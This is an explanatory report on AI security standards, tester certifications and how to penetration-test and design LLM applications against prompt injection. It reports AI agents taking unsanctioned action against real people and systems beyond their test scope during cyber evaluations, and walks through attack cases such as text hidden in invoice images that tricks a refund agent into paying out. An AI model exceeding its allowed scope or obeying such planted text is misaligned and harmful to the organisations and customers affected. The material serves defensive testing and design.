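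### Whether to wait for better standards

Standards bodies have good reasons to wait. If a standard had adopted Anthropic's older automated attacker as its test, it could have favoured the wrong model for years. Suppliers that need a certificate also tend to design their products to pass the test. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* points out that an ISO standard takes three years or more, while AI risks and controls change daily. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and its planners could hardly have foreseen how companies would use agents by the time it came out.

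But companies are adopting AI without waiting for the standards, and their customers need something to put in contracts. Early standards can also improve with use. ISO27001security expects ISO to build on the good parts of its first edition and drop the worst. OWASP's web verification standard also started out untried and later became the model for OWASP's AI standard.

The EU's postponement supports both sides. Lawmakers set a deadline before the standards existed, and according to the regulation that moved it, the delays had made compliance more of a burden than expected. Companies that prepared early for the August 2026 deadline took on costs that slower competitors could put off. However, without a deadline the standards bodies might have taken even longer, and the postponement leaves buyers of high-risk systems without the promised legal protection until at least December 2027.

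The case for waiting to set standards is strongest for pass marks on resistance to attack, because the evidence changes every few months. It is much weaker for permissions, logs, vulnerability reporting and the disclosure of known threats, which an assessor can check without determining how well a model resists prompt injection. For attack tests, a standard could require suppliers to publish which attacker they tested against, how many attempts it made and how often it succeeded, and let each buyer decide what is acceptable.

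ETSI's division of the work could allow this. Its European Standard can hold the lasting requirements, and the test details can go into a technical specification that ETSI revises more often. ETSI published the first version of its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and took another eight months to turn them into a European Standard. The test is not yet available to buyers.

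## Certificates for testers and accreditation for testing firms

A buyer who relies on a penetration test report has to trust the people who wrote it. AI security now has several exams for testers and an accreditation for firms, most of them launched in 2026. But there is little evidence yet that employers or clients require these credentials, or that those who hold them are better at finding flaws.

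### How an exam earns trust

A certificate helps an employer only if people who pass the exam are more likely to do the job well. Issuers try to establish this by surveying practitioners about the job, writing an outline and questions, testing the exam on volunteers, and then setting a pass mark. Employers then decide whether to recognise the certificate.

ISC2, a nonprofit best known for the CISSP, a general security certificate, is partway through this process for an AI security exam. Its July announcement, *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (ISC2, 2026), argues that the profession has no globally recognised standard for checking AI security expertise. ISC2 had already added AI questions to all nine of its existing exams, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026), but members and employers kept asking for a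 separate certificate. In *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*, Dubie (2026) reported that ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, saw "significant knowledge gaps" in company security teams, particularly about prompt injection, data poisoning and model inversion (working out training data from a model's behaviour).

ISC2 began work on its AI security certification with a job task analysis, a survey that typically asks practitioners which tasks they do and how important each one is. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 10,000 professionals took part. The sample is large, but the participants were volunteers, and few people can have done this job for long. The survey also records current practice, which may not be good practice. For example, if most testers try each attack once, the results will show that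 as normal.

AI security jobs are still being defined. In October, ISC2 launched a coalition to map the future of AI security careers, as Poireault (2026) reported in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*.

The survey led to an exam outline with six domains:

- AI concepts and security fundamentals
- governance, ethics, risk and compliance
- data management, privacy and model security
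- secure architecture, engineering and access management
- secure operations and incident response
- threats, testing and lifecycle management

Testing is only part of one domain, so a pass will be evidence of broad knowledge but fairly weak evidence that someone can attack an AI system.

ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers to take a pilot exam in December 2026. A pilot lets the issuer find questions that are ambiguous or too easy, or that strong candidates get wrong as often as weak ones. Volunteers may get little feedback. GIAC, a certification body whose exams accompany SANS courses, didn't disclose exact scores when it piloted one of its AI exams. Anyone who passed the pilot earned the certificate, and GIAC offered everyone else a free attempt at the final version.

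Issuers often set the pass mark by asking experts how a barely competent candidate would do on each question. GIAC used what it calls a "psychometric standard-setting study" for each of two AI exams, and set the pass marks at 67% and 70%. The exam with the higher pass mark isn't necessarily harder to pass, because its questions may be easier.

ISC2 expects to launch the exam in the first quarter of 2027, and its chief executive, Scott Beale, thinks January is possible. A January launch would leave only a few weeks to analyse the pilot, which may be enough time to remove bad questions but is far too short to find out whether people who passed do better work.

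Candidates will also need four years of paid experience in cybersecurity or AI-related fields. At least two of those years must be in cybersecurity, and candidates need a year in two or more of the exam's domains. But an active CISSP, or any of five other ISC2 certificates, can replace the whole requirement, so a CISSP holder who has never worked on an AI system could qualify by passing the exam. Employers therefore shouldn't treat the certificate as proof of four years in AI security.

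### The exams already on sale

The main AI security exams differ in what they test, and only some of them require candidates to do practical work.

| Credential | Main subject | Is the exam practical? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompTIA SecAI+ | Defence, with some management and AI-enabled security work | Partly | Since 17 February 2026 |
| ISACA AAISM | Management | No | On sale |
| EXIN AI Security Professional | Management and defence | No | Since 3 September 2026 |
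| GIAC GAIPS | Defence and auditing | Yes | General sale from 28 July 2026 |
| GIAC GAIPT | Hands-on attack | Yes | With a course only, until 9 February 2027 |
| OffSec OSAI+ | Hands-on attack | Yes | On sale |

CompTIA's *SecAI+* exam has up to 60 questions in 60 minutes. Some are multiple-choice and others are "performance-based", meaning candidates carry out a task. Candidates have about a minute per question, so the tasks can't be very long. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam, governance 19% and basic concepts 17%. The other 24% covers "AI-assisted security", such as using AI to detect threats. For an employer who wants somebody to protect a chatbot, that part of the exam tests a different skill.

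ISACA's AAISM certificate is for people who manage AI security. According to ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management*, it is open to people who already hold the CISSP or the CISM, ISACA's certificate for security managers. ISACA divides the exam's 90 questions among governance (31%), risk management (31%) and technologies and controls (38%). One successful candidate, writing on ISACA's website, recommended reviewing practice questions and rereading the manual, and finished the multiple-choice exam with at least 45 minutes to spare. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with an exam that tests what managers know. Passing it wouldn't show an employer whether the candidate could get a confidential file out of an email assistant.

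EXIN, a Dutch certification company, built its exam on OWASP's AI Exchange. Its launch statement, *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026), says the certificate proves that a person can recognise attacks on AI systems and govern the use of AI. According to EXIN, the exam has 40 scenario-based questions, lasts 90 minutes and has a pass mark of 65% (26 correct answers). It has no entry requirements. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and developed the EXIN course, claims only that candidates can now show they understand a body of knowledge, which seems right for an exam of this kind. The certificate is not an OWASP certificate, because OWASP doesn't endorse certification providers.

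GIAC has at least four AI exams, but only two are mainly about AI security. GAIPS covers auditing and securing generative AI applications, and GIAC tests this partly through tasks on virtual machines. GAIPT is the closest to a penetration tester's work. Its candidates have to find and exploit flaws in chatbots, agents and systems that retrieve documents, and GIAC lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the subjects. The other two, GOAA and GASAE, are about using AI for security work. GOAA covers using AI to write phishing emails and to find flaws in ordinary websites, and GASAE covers automating security work with agents. An employer could easily confuse GOAA, the "Offensive AI Analyst", with GAIPT, the "AI Penetration Tester", since both are practical exams in attack with "AI" in the title.

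New exams of this kind keep appearing. The training company Hack The Box announced its Certified Offensive AI Expert exam in April 2026, according to Billieres, a penetration tester who prepared for it.

### What a hands-on exam can measure

OffSec tests candidates with a practical exam. The accompanying course, *AI-300*, costs at least $1,749 and has 50 to 100 hours of material. Candidates have 24 hours to break into an imitation company network that contains AI systems, and another 24 hours to submit a report. Two separate routes lead into the network, each through three machines. This design fits the view of OffSec's Goh that serious attackers mostly reach AI systems through ordinary networks.

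The exam has eight scored targets worth 100 points, and the pass mark is 75. OffSec gives 15 points for each AI-focused machine, 10 for each conventional one and 5 for the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on the network. These values add up to 100 only if five targets are AI-focused, worth 75 points together, two are conventional and one is the domain controller. A candidate who misses two AI-focused targets can score at most 70, so even an experienced network tester must break into at least four of them to pass.

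The reporting rules suit AI systems less well. OffSec requires reports so detailed that a competent reader could repeat each attack by copying and pasting the steps. This works for most conventional flaws. But a prompt injection that succeeds 24% of the time, like the two in the email assistant example, would usually fail on the first repeat, however carefully the candidate documented it. OffSec may have chosen attacks that work reliably, which would make marking fairer. But candidates would then not have to estimate how often an attack works, which is one of the most important parts of testing a real AI system.

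OffSec expects candidates to use AI throughout the exam and warns that those who don't will probably find it extremely difficult. A pass is therefore evidence of skill in using AI for security work as well as in AI security. Testers use these tools in their jobs, so banning them would make the exam less realistic. But an employer can't tell from the certificate how much the candidate understood and how much the AI did. The written report doesn't fully solve this, because AI can help write that too.

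### Accreditation for testing firms

CREST launched two accreditations with very similar names four weeks apart in the summer of 2026. One assesses how firms use AI in their own testing, and the other whether they can test AI systems.

The accreditation for firms that use AI grew out of nine principles that CREST published in March. These include telling clients when testers use AI, keeping records that an auditor can check, protecting client data, and having a fallback if the AI fails. Poireault (2026), in *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*, reported that 73 firms, about a tenth of CREST's members, had signed a charter based on the principles by its launch on 9 July. The charter also requires a qualified person to keep final oversight of the AI. CREST describes this as self-regulation and hopes it will make "regulation less necessary", which would benefit its members.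 But its chief executive, Nick Benson, said the industry needed to move quickly from principles to standards that someone could assess independently.

CREST's AI-Enabled Penetration Testing module followed on 28 July, alongside new general requirements on how firms govern their use of AI (CREST, 2026). The module is an optional addition to CREST's ordinary accreditation for penetration testing. CREST can enforce it through its existing complaints and discipline process, which gives the module more force than the charter (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). Ten firms had earned the accreditation by 3 September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

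A firm could earn this module by using AI responsibly to test ordinary websites, even if it had never attacked a chatbot. The list of ten firms therefore doesn't help a buyer who wants an AI system tested, and it may leave out firms that are excellent at attacking chatbots by hand, since they would have no use for the module.

That buyer needs CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation, which *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 25 August. It sets requirements for firms that test systems containing generative AI or LLMs. Before it launched, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, buyers had no independent way to check whether a firm understood the technology it was testing. Benson made a similar point in IoT Insider, distinguishing between offering these tests and being able to do them well. Accreditation for firms, the last item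 on the yardstick from the first section, now exists for AI security, but at little more than three months old it is too new to tell whether clients will ask for it or whether accredited firms find more flaws.

The British government has its own scheme for penetration testing firms, called CHECK. The NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* has separate sections for the company, its testing methods and its reports. CHECK covers penetration testing in general, so membership alone doesn't show that a firm can test AI systems.

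Advertisements for AI testing can make these distinctions hard to see. According to IoT Insider, the security company Outpost24 offers an AI testing service that draws on "more than five years of CREST-certified expertise" and follows the methodology of OffSec's AI-300 course. The five years can't refer to CREST's accreditation for testing AI, which is much newer. AI-300 is more relevant, but a course teaches people how to attack and doesn't assess how a firm applies the training. The service may well be good, and a buyer could find out more by asking who will do the test and whether they passed the exam.

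### Whether there are standard certifications

AI security certifications already exist. *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026) lists three of the big certification bodies as offering AI security exams. ISC2's claim that the profession has no globally recognised standard is still defensible, because several competing certificates don't amount to one standard. A certificate would be standard if many employers required it, if they could compare it with others, or if it reliably identified skilled people.

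Employers do use security certificates in general to choose between applicants. David Gadd, a recruiter quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *You're Hired! The Truth About Certifications in Cybersecurity Careers*, said that companies increasingly treat them as "barriers to entry", partly because software searches applications for the names of certificates. Abnormal AI's *Which Cybersecurity Certifications Do Employers Value Most?* says that certificates on the US Defense Department's approved list are often compulsory for government and defence contractor jobs. Abnormal AI is a security vendor, but it has no obvious commercial interest in that claim.

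None of this shows that employers require the new AI certificates. *U.S. Demand for AI Certifications*, a study of job advertisements by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found little data on how many people completed AI certificates or what happened to their careers. The study predates these exams and covers AI skills in general, so it can't settle the question. Someone could settle it with fairly little effort by counting how many current job advertisements and public tenders require each AI security certificate and how many only prefer it.

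Even if employers began to require a particular certificate, they might do so because it was familiar. ISC2 has an advantage because employers already use its certificates as a rough guide to knowledge and experience.

The certificates are also hard to compare. CompTIA's pass mark is 600 on a scale from 100 to 900, EXIN's is 65% and OffSec's is 75 points out of 100, but these marks don't show which exam is hardest. CompTIA and OffSec don't give pass rates on their exam pages. Pass rates would help only a little more, because an exam that attracts experts could have a high pass rate and still be difficult.

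Evidence that certificates predict skill is weak throughout cybersecurity. NIST describes an Immersive Labs survey of more than 570 senior security leaders. Almost all their organisations encouraged staff to get certificates, but only 32% of the leaders said certificates were effective at mitigating cyber threats. The survey measured opinions, not performance, and Immersive Labs sells hands-on exercises that compete with conventional certificates. Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) reports that recruiters also warned applicants against collecting too many certificates.

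A better study would give testers with and without a certificate the same AI system, with flaws planted in it, and count the flaws each group found. If certificate holders did better, an employer could use the certificate to choose between applicants, even if the holders had been more skilled before they took the exam. A tester deciding whether to pay for a course would also need to know whether the course had improved people's skills. Until someone runs such a study, it is sensible to follow the advice in Forrester's *Acknowledging Our Love-Hate Relationship With Security Certifications* to list certificates as preferred and use practical exercises to judge what applicants can do.

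### Whether the exams have come too early

One objection to all these exams is that they fix a syllabus while knowledge of the field is still immature. CompTIA's (2025) exam objectives for SecAI+ already show some signs of this. They include "insecure plug-in design" and "overreliance", two headings from OWASP's 2023 list of LLM risks that don't appear in the 2026 list. They also describe hallucinations as a kind of attack, although a model can invent facts without an attacker. CompTIA expects to retire this version about three years after launch, which would be early 2029.

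Other issuers work on similar timescales. ISC2 (2026) updates its exams every three years, and certificates from GIAC's pilot of GAIPS are valid until July 2030. AI companies will probably have replaced their models many times by then, so the certificate will be evidence only that its holder understood the AI systems of 2026.

In reply, EXIN's *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* argues that information about AI security is plentiful but varies in quality and comes in no obvious order. Without a syllabus, learners have to piece one together from conference talks and blog posts. EXIN sells the syllabus, but it is useful to learners whether or not the exam identifies skilled people. CompTIA also says that its lists are only examples and that it keeps updating its questions. Practical exams may be even easier to keep current, since an issuer can replace the machines that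 candidates attack without changing the skills it tests.

The objection is convincing for questions about named attacks, which go out of date quickly, but much less so for the access controls, rate limits and restricted permissions that CompTIA's objectives also cover. Security staff used all of these long before LLMs. Statistics won't go out of date either, yet neither CompTIA's objectives nor GAIPT's mention measuring how often an attack succeeds. A certified tester might therefore know the latest attacks and still report a system as safe after trying each only once.

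## What changes for penetration testers and defenders

Testers and defenders have to work on AI systems before the profession has settled how to test them. Testers can still produce useful results, but they have to agree with the client on several things that need no discussion in an ordinary penetration test, such as how many times to repeat each attack. Defenders have to assume that some attacks will succeed and design the system so that those attacks do little harm.

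### Deciding what to test

The tester and the client first decide whether to test the model, the application around it, or both. The tester can send inputs straight to the model, bypassing the application's filters and tools, or to the application, as a customer or an outsider would. Testing the application is usually more useful, because most clients rent their model from a supplier and can't fix it. Clients still need this testing when the supplier has tested the model. Microsoft has red-teamed the OpenAI models it hosts, but it tells customers to do their own red teaming because each application's context is unique.

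Microsoft's AI red team has also mostly tested products other than models. Models made up 24% of the 100 products in its January 2025 review, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were apps, features, plugins and copilots (assistants built into other software).

Testing the bare model as well as the application makes sense if the client trained the model, is choosing between two models, or wants to know which part of the system stops an attack. If an attack works on the bare model but fails on the application, the client is relying on the filters and should retest whenever the filters change.

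The scope may also include other companies' systems. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), a security firm's account of its AI tests, describes a retailer that hired another company to build its chatbot. The chatbot connects to the retailer's customer records in Salesforce. The contract for such a test should specify whose systems the tester may attack and who receives the findings.

### Getting permission from the supplier

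A client can authorise a test of its own application, but it usually can't authorise an attack on somebody else's model. Under its fairly permissive rules, Microsoft encourages customers to try to break through an AI system's boundaries, including restrictions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), as long as they stay within their own accounts. Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests on Azure, its cloud service, in 2017. An outside testing firm still needs the client's written authorisation, which should be part of the service agreement.

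Other companies are stricter. The *Red Teaming* policy of OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, requires approval before any such test, including prompt injection, because most suppliers' terms don't support it. In late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic allows security testing of systems that the tester owns or has the owner's permission to test. A client that rents Claude doesn't own the model, so the tester should ask Anthropic in writing whether the client's permission is enough. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* allows penetration tests of listed services on Amazon's cloud without prior approval, so a tester needs to check that the list covers the client's model.

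Microsoft's rules also contain limits that affect AI tests. They prohibit automated testing that generates "excessive traffic", but don't give a number. They prohibit using Microsoft services for phishing, which could rule out sending employees deceptive emails to see whether they approve a malicious action. Once testers find a vulnerability in a Microsoft service, they must report it and may not exploit it beyond an initial proof of concept. Measuring how often a prompt injection works requires repeating it, so testers may want to ask beforehand whether Microsoft would treat a successful injection as a flaw in its service or in the client's application.

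Testers who skip this step take a risk. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protections for outside researchers. If a supplier suspends the client's account during a test, the client's live chatbot may stop working too. A separate test account avoids that, but it needs the same settings as the live one.

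Microsoft may also interrupt a test that follows all its rules. The tester should then report the remaining runs as untested, because the tester cannot tell from them whether the model would have resisted the attacks, and an attacker who used many accounts might not have triggered the same block.

### Fixing versions and budgeting runs

The tester records the versions of the model, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters, and which documents the assistant can search. The tester also asks the supplier for a model version that won't change during the test. If there isn't one, the tester can repeat an attack with a known success rate at the start and end of the test. If the attack works in 12 of 30 runs on Monday and 3 of 30 on Friday, something in the system has probably changed, because chance alone would rarely cause such a large drop. The tester then shouldn't combine the results from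 the two days.

OWASP also advises testers to confirm that the controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, a tester can't distinguish a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

Suppose a client wants to try 40 test cases through five input routes: the chat window, uploaded files, emails, support tickets and web pages. That makes 200 combinations. Running each one 30 times takes 6,000 runs, or about 33 hours at 20 seconds a run. The table compares this plan with smaller and larger ones, using the earlier formula for repeated tries.

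| Runs of each combination | Total runs | Time at 20 seconds a run | Chance of missing an attack that works 2% of the time | Upper bound on the success rate if no run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 hour | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 11 hours | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 6,000 | 33 hours | 55% | 10% |
| 150 | 30,000 | 167 hours | 5% | 2% |

Thirty runs will nearly always reveal an attack that works 20% of the time, but will more often than not miss one that works 2% of the time. If a client needs to rule out rare successes, the tester could divide the same 6,000 runs differently, using 2,000 to run every combination 10 times and the other 4,000 to run the 40 most worrying combinations another 100 times each. These might include combinations where the agent began to follow the hidden text and those that could do the most harm.

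The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has released optstop, an open-source tool that automates some of these choices when evaluating language models. It keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

The tester's time may cost more than the machine time. If a tester takes 15 minutes to adapt each test case to each route, the 200 combinations take 50 hours. The 6,000 runs cover only attacks that the tester prepared in advance, so the budget should also include several days for adaptive attacks.

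### Agreeing what counts as a failure

The tester and the client should agree in writing on what counts as a failure before the first run, because afterwards both may be tempted to choose a definition that suits the results. They also have to decide how to treat partial successes.

An agent might ignore the hidden text, draft the malicious email and wait for approval, or send it. If the tester records these outcomes separately, the client can see whether the model or the approval step stopped the attack.

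Where possible, the definition should be something a program can check, because a language model as accurate as the Oulu framework's judge would misjudge about 480 of 6,000 runs.

### Reporting and dating the result

OWASP wants the test report to give each finding's success rate and the steps to reproduce it. If an attack through support tickets worked in 6 of 30 runs, the report should give both numbers, because "20%" alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. With only 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The report should also give a separate rate for each combination tested.

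Untested areas belong in the findings of a penetration test report. For example, the tester might write that the test did not include images, languages other than English, or conversations longer than ten messages. Otherwise, a reader could take "no successful attacks" to cover all three.

The report also needs the test dates and the versions tested, because a model update can make the measured success rates out of date. Other results last longer. For example, if ordinary code prevents the assistant from emailing outside addresses, that finding holds until somebody changes the code or the permissions. If the report separates the two kinds of result, the client can see which tests to repeat after an update.

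Retests can be much smaller than the original test. Testing 20 important combinations 30 times each takes 600 runs, or a little over three hours, so a client could repeat the retest after every model update. If an attack never succeeds in 30 runs after a repair, the tester can rule out a 20% success rate, but not a 2% one.

### How AI tools change testers' own work

Testing firms have adopted AI quickly. Poireault reported that in CREST's March 2026 research, 69% of cybersecurity providers had integrated AI into daily service delivery and 76% had increased their use of it over the past year. Most use it for supporting tasks. According to CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing*, 47% use it to write reports and 44% for scanning, but only 9% for autonomous testing by agents.

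A second CREST study, published in November, covered threat-led penetration testing, which imitates the attackers most likely to target a particular client. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of providers in the study used AI beyond experimentation. The sample was only 26 providers, so that is about 21 firms. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out tests by itself, but one commercial provider did.

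Clients also seem unwilling to leave testing entirely to AI. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a Cobalt survey in which the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation for testing fell by 20 percentage points, a result that suits Cobalt's business.

The tools are improving fast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

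Firms have good reason to limit such tools, because an agent can act outside the agreed scope. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine cyber tests. Testing firms need to enforce the scope with network restrictions and stop conditions, because telling the agent what it may attack isn't enough.

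These limits affect what a test proves. A threat-led test should show whether the client's defenders notice and respond to a realistic attack. If a person has to approve each of the AI's steps, the delays may give the defenders time that a real attacker wouldn't. CREST recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions. It also warns that biases in AI models could introduce generic patterns, making it harder to tell one attacker from another. A client who pays for an imitation of a particular criminal group might then get a test that could represent almost any attacker.

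In the November study, 92% of respondents said testers need the client's explicit approval before submitting client information to an outside AI service. This is especially relevant when testing an AI system, because logs of successful attacks may contain confidential documents that the system leaked. A tester who uses an outside language model to judge those logs sends any leaked documents to another company.

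### Designing for an attack that succeeds

David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all available protections are in place. He also tells them to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. Somebody with authority over the system therefore has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and should record the reasons.

David C wants designers to rely mainly on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, rather than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing, a rule that comes from a discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the access the company would give that stranger, so it couldn't open internal files.

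This makes an email assistant less useful, because people want it to read a stranger's message and then act on it. Designers can keep some of that usefulness by dividing the work. One model reads the email but has no tools and can return only a specific item, such as a proposed meeting date. Ordinary code checks that the result is a date before another part of the system uses it. Hidden instructions in the email could still produce the wrong date, but they couldn't make the system send a file. David C calls a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design. David C also points to a later paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on which architecture suits which situation.

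Designers should also limit what an agent can read. Kroll tested a telephone agent that verified callers by asking about their past transactions and could then reset their passwords. A successful injection could have disclosed the transactions and let the attacker take over the account. Kroll thought the design fitted the client's risk tolerance because it copied a process that human call centres had used for years. But the agent may not need to see the transactions, because a separate program could choose the question, compare the caller's answer with the records, and tell the agent only whether it matches.

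### Removing one permission

Another of Kroll's cases shows how much a single permission can matter, in this case the permission to issue refunds. A retailer let customers upload a picture of a receipt or invoice, and an AI agent checked the purchase and automatically issued a refund if everything matched. The agent was supposed to send anomalies to a person for review, but Kroll's testers overlaid text on an invoice image and got it to approve the refund immediately.

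Suppose an attacker submits 100 false invoices for £200 each to a system like this, and the hidden text works 20% of the time. The retailer loses about £4,000. It could try to train the model or filter the images, but it could also remove the agent's permission to issue refunds. The agent would still read the invoice and fill in a claim. Ordinary code would then look up the order in the customer's account, check that nobody had already refunded it, and pay no more than the original price. Claims without a matching order would go to staff.

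| | Agent can issue refunds | Agent can only file a claim |
|---|---|---|
| How often the hidden text fools the agent | 20% | 20% |
| Refund for something the customer never bought | The system pays | Staff review the claim |
| Refund above the original price | The system pays | The code caps the amount |
| Refund for a real purchase that doesn't qualify for one | The system pays | The system may still pay, up to the original price |
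| How to test the limit | Many repeated attacks | A few direct requests to the payment code |

The attack succeeds as often as before, but the 100 false invoices now earn the attacker nothing unless the staff make a mistake. A customer could still use the hidden text to get a refund for a real purchase that doesn't qualify. The retailer could require a person to approve those refunds too, or accept the loss because it can't exceed the purchase price. The change also reduces the testing needed, since the payment code gives the same answer every time.

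### Approval, monitoring and retesting

Some agents need permissions that could do serious harm. Their owners can require a person to approve irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer or paying a new supplier. The approval screen should show the recipient, amount or attachment from the actual request. The agent's own summary isn't safe to rely on, because hidden instructions may have influenced it too.

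Frequent approval requests can wear people down, so owners should reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. For example, the system could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so the user can cancel them, or move deleted files to a folder from which staff can restore them. The agent shouldn't be able to shorten the delay or empty the folder.

Defenders also need records, and David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all the model's inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Staff must know what normal use looks like to recognise a strange pattern, such as an assistant suddenly searching for salary files at night. Full logs will contain personal and confidential information, so the owner should restrict access and set a deletion date. OWASP recommends testing whether an agent under attack can suppress or alter its own logs.

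The owner should retest after any change that could affect the agent's behaviour or powers, including a new model, system prompt, tool or source of documents, even if the change looks minor. For instance, adding a shared calendar may let outsiders put text in front of the agent through meeting invitations. OWASP also suggests checking that document deletions and new access restrictions reach the assistant's search index and any stored copies. Otherwise, the assistant may keep quoting a file that the company thinks it has removed.

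### Why two reports may not be comparable

Suppose two competent firms test the same email assistant with the same 40 test cases, trying each case through the same five routes. Three of the 200 combinations let an attacker steal a confidential file 20% of the time, and the others never work. One firm runs each combination once and has a 51% chance of finding nothing. The other runs each combination 30 times and gets about 18 successes in 6,000 runs.

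The firm that found nothing could honestly report that all its attacks failed. The other could report a success rate of 0.3%, or three ways to steal a file that each work about one time in five. If the reports were about two competing products, a buyer would probably choose the one with no successful attacks, even though the two were equally weak. The comparison would be even harder if the firms had chosen different attacks or tested different versions.

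Credentials can't solve this problem, because two well-qualified testers may make different choices. But buyers are in a position to ask for more detail. CREST found that many providers expect clients to request evidence of validation, governance and human oversight. CREST also expects that providers will have to show exactly what they use AI for, how people check it, and how the findings stand up to scrutiny. A buyer could ask:

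- Did you test the model, the whole application or both, and through which input routes?
- Which versions, settings and permissions did you test, and on what dates?
- Where did the attacks come from, and did you change them after they failed?
- How many times did you try each attack through each route, and how often did the most successful one work?
- How did you decide whether an attack had succeeded, and how often is that check wrong?
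- What counted as a failure, and did the client agree to it before the test?
- What did you leave out, and did anyone interrupt or restrict the test?
- What harm could a successful attack do with the agent's current permissions?
- Which parts of the work did AI do, where did the client's data go, and what did a person check?
- Which changes to the system would make the results out of date?

The question about the most successful attack is probably the most revealing, because a firm that tried each attack only once can't give a meaningful success rate. A buyer commissioning both tests can also require both firms to run the same 20 attacks 30 times each, then let them try whatever else they like. The shared attacks would make the reports comparable, while the rest would still benefit from each firm's skill. The buyer should change the shared set regularly, since suppliers could otherwise train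 their systems to resist those particular attacks.

### How much of this is ordinary security?

Goh sees an AI model as just another privileged part of the network, which suggests that ordinary security practices, such as access controls, patches and careful design, already cover most of the risk. Much of the advice to defenders supports this, since limited permissions, logs and approval for large payments are all older than LLMs.

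Kroll, which completed over 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025, concludes that threat modelling and penetration testing still matter, though it sells both services. One client's healthcare app used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. According to Kroll, developers using the standard have to implement authentication and authorisation themselves, which is a common source of errors. The testers also got the app to produce a health guide containing malicious code that could have stolen patients' data. Web developers have long known how to stop a page from running code inserted into its text.

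The earlier figures from IBM and OWASP support this. Many breached organisations lacked access controls on their AI, and prompt injection ranked low in the incident data, although that data may miss many attacks.

In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC had said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency was describing attacks made with AI on systems of all kinds, so its statement suggests that a company should fix its ordinary weaknesses soon, but doesn't show how attackers get into AI systems.

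The refund case is evidence against Goh's view. The testers used the upload form much as any customer would, without stealing a password or breaking into a network. Ordinary controls could have limited the loss, but testers doing an ordinary penetration test might never have put instructions in an invoice image, so they might not have discovered that those controls were needed.

Sometimes a chatbot's answers are themselves harmful, and restricting its permissions can't prevent this. Kroll tested an online pharmacy's chatbot that used a collection of drug information sheets to answer questions. The testers bypassed its filter and made it give inaccurate drug information. The pharmacy could prevent the chatbot from changing prescriptions or reading customer records, but it couldn't stop it from talking about drugs without defeating its purpose. The pharmacy would need repeated, adaptive tests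 to measure how often attackers can corrupt the answers and whether they can corrupt those given to other customers.

AISI's December result also casts doubt on whether ordinary security discipline is enough against attackers who use AI. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the simulated network had a threat model and a security design review, and its builders hadn't intentionally planted a way in. Both models still broke in. But ordinary discipline also includes monitoring, and a security team might have stopped them. Even so, the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

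Nobody has measured how much ordinary security reduces the risk to AI systems. Researchers could estimate this by judging whether a standard control would have prevented the attack or limited the harm in each incident that OWASP classified. The estimate would still depend on which incidents people had reported. In the meantime, an owner with a small budget should start with permissions and access controls, because they reduce the damage from both prompt injection and ordinary intrusions. An owner whose agent reads text from strangers should also pay testers to attack the agent repeatedly.
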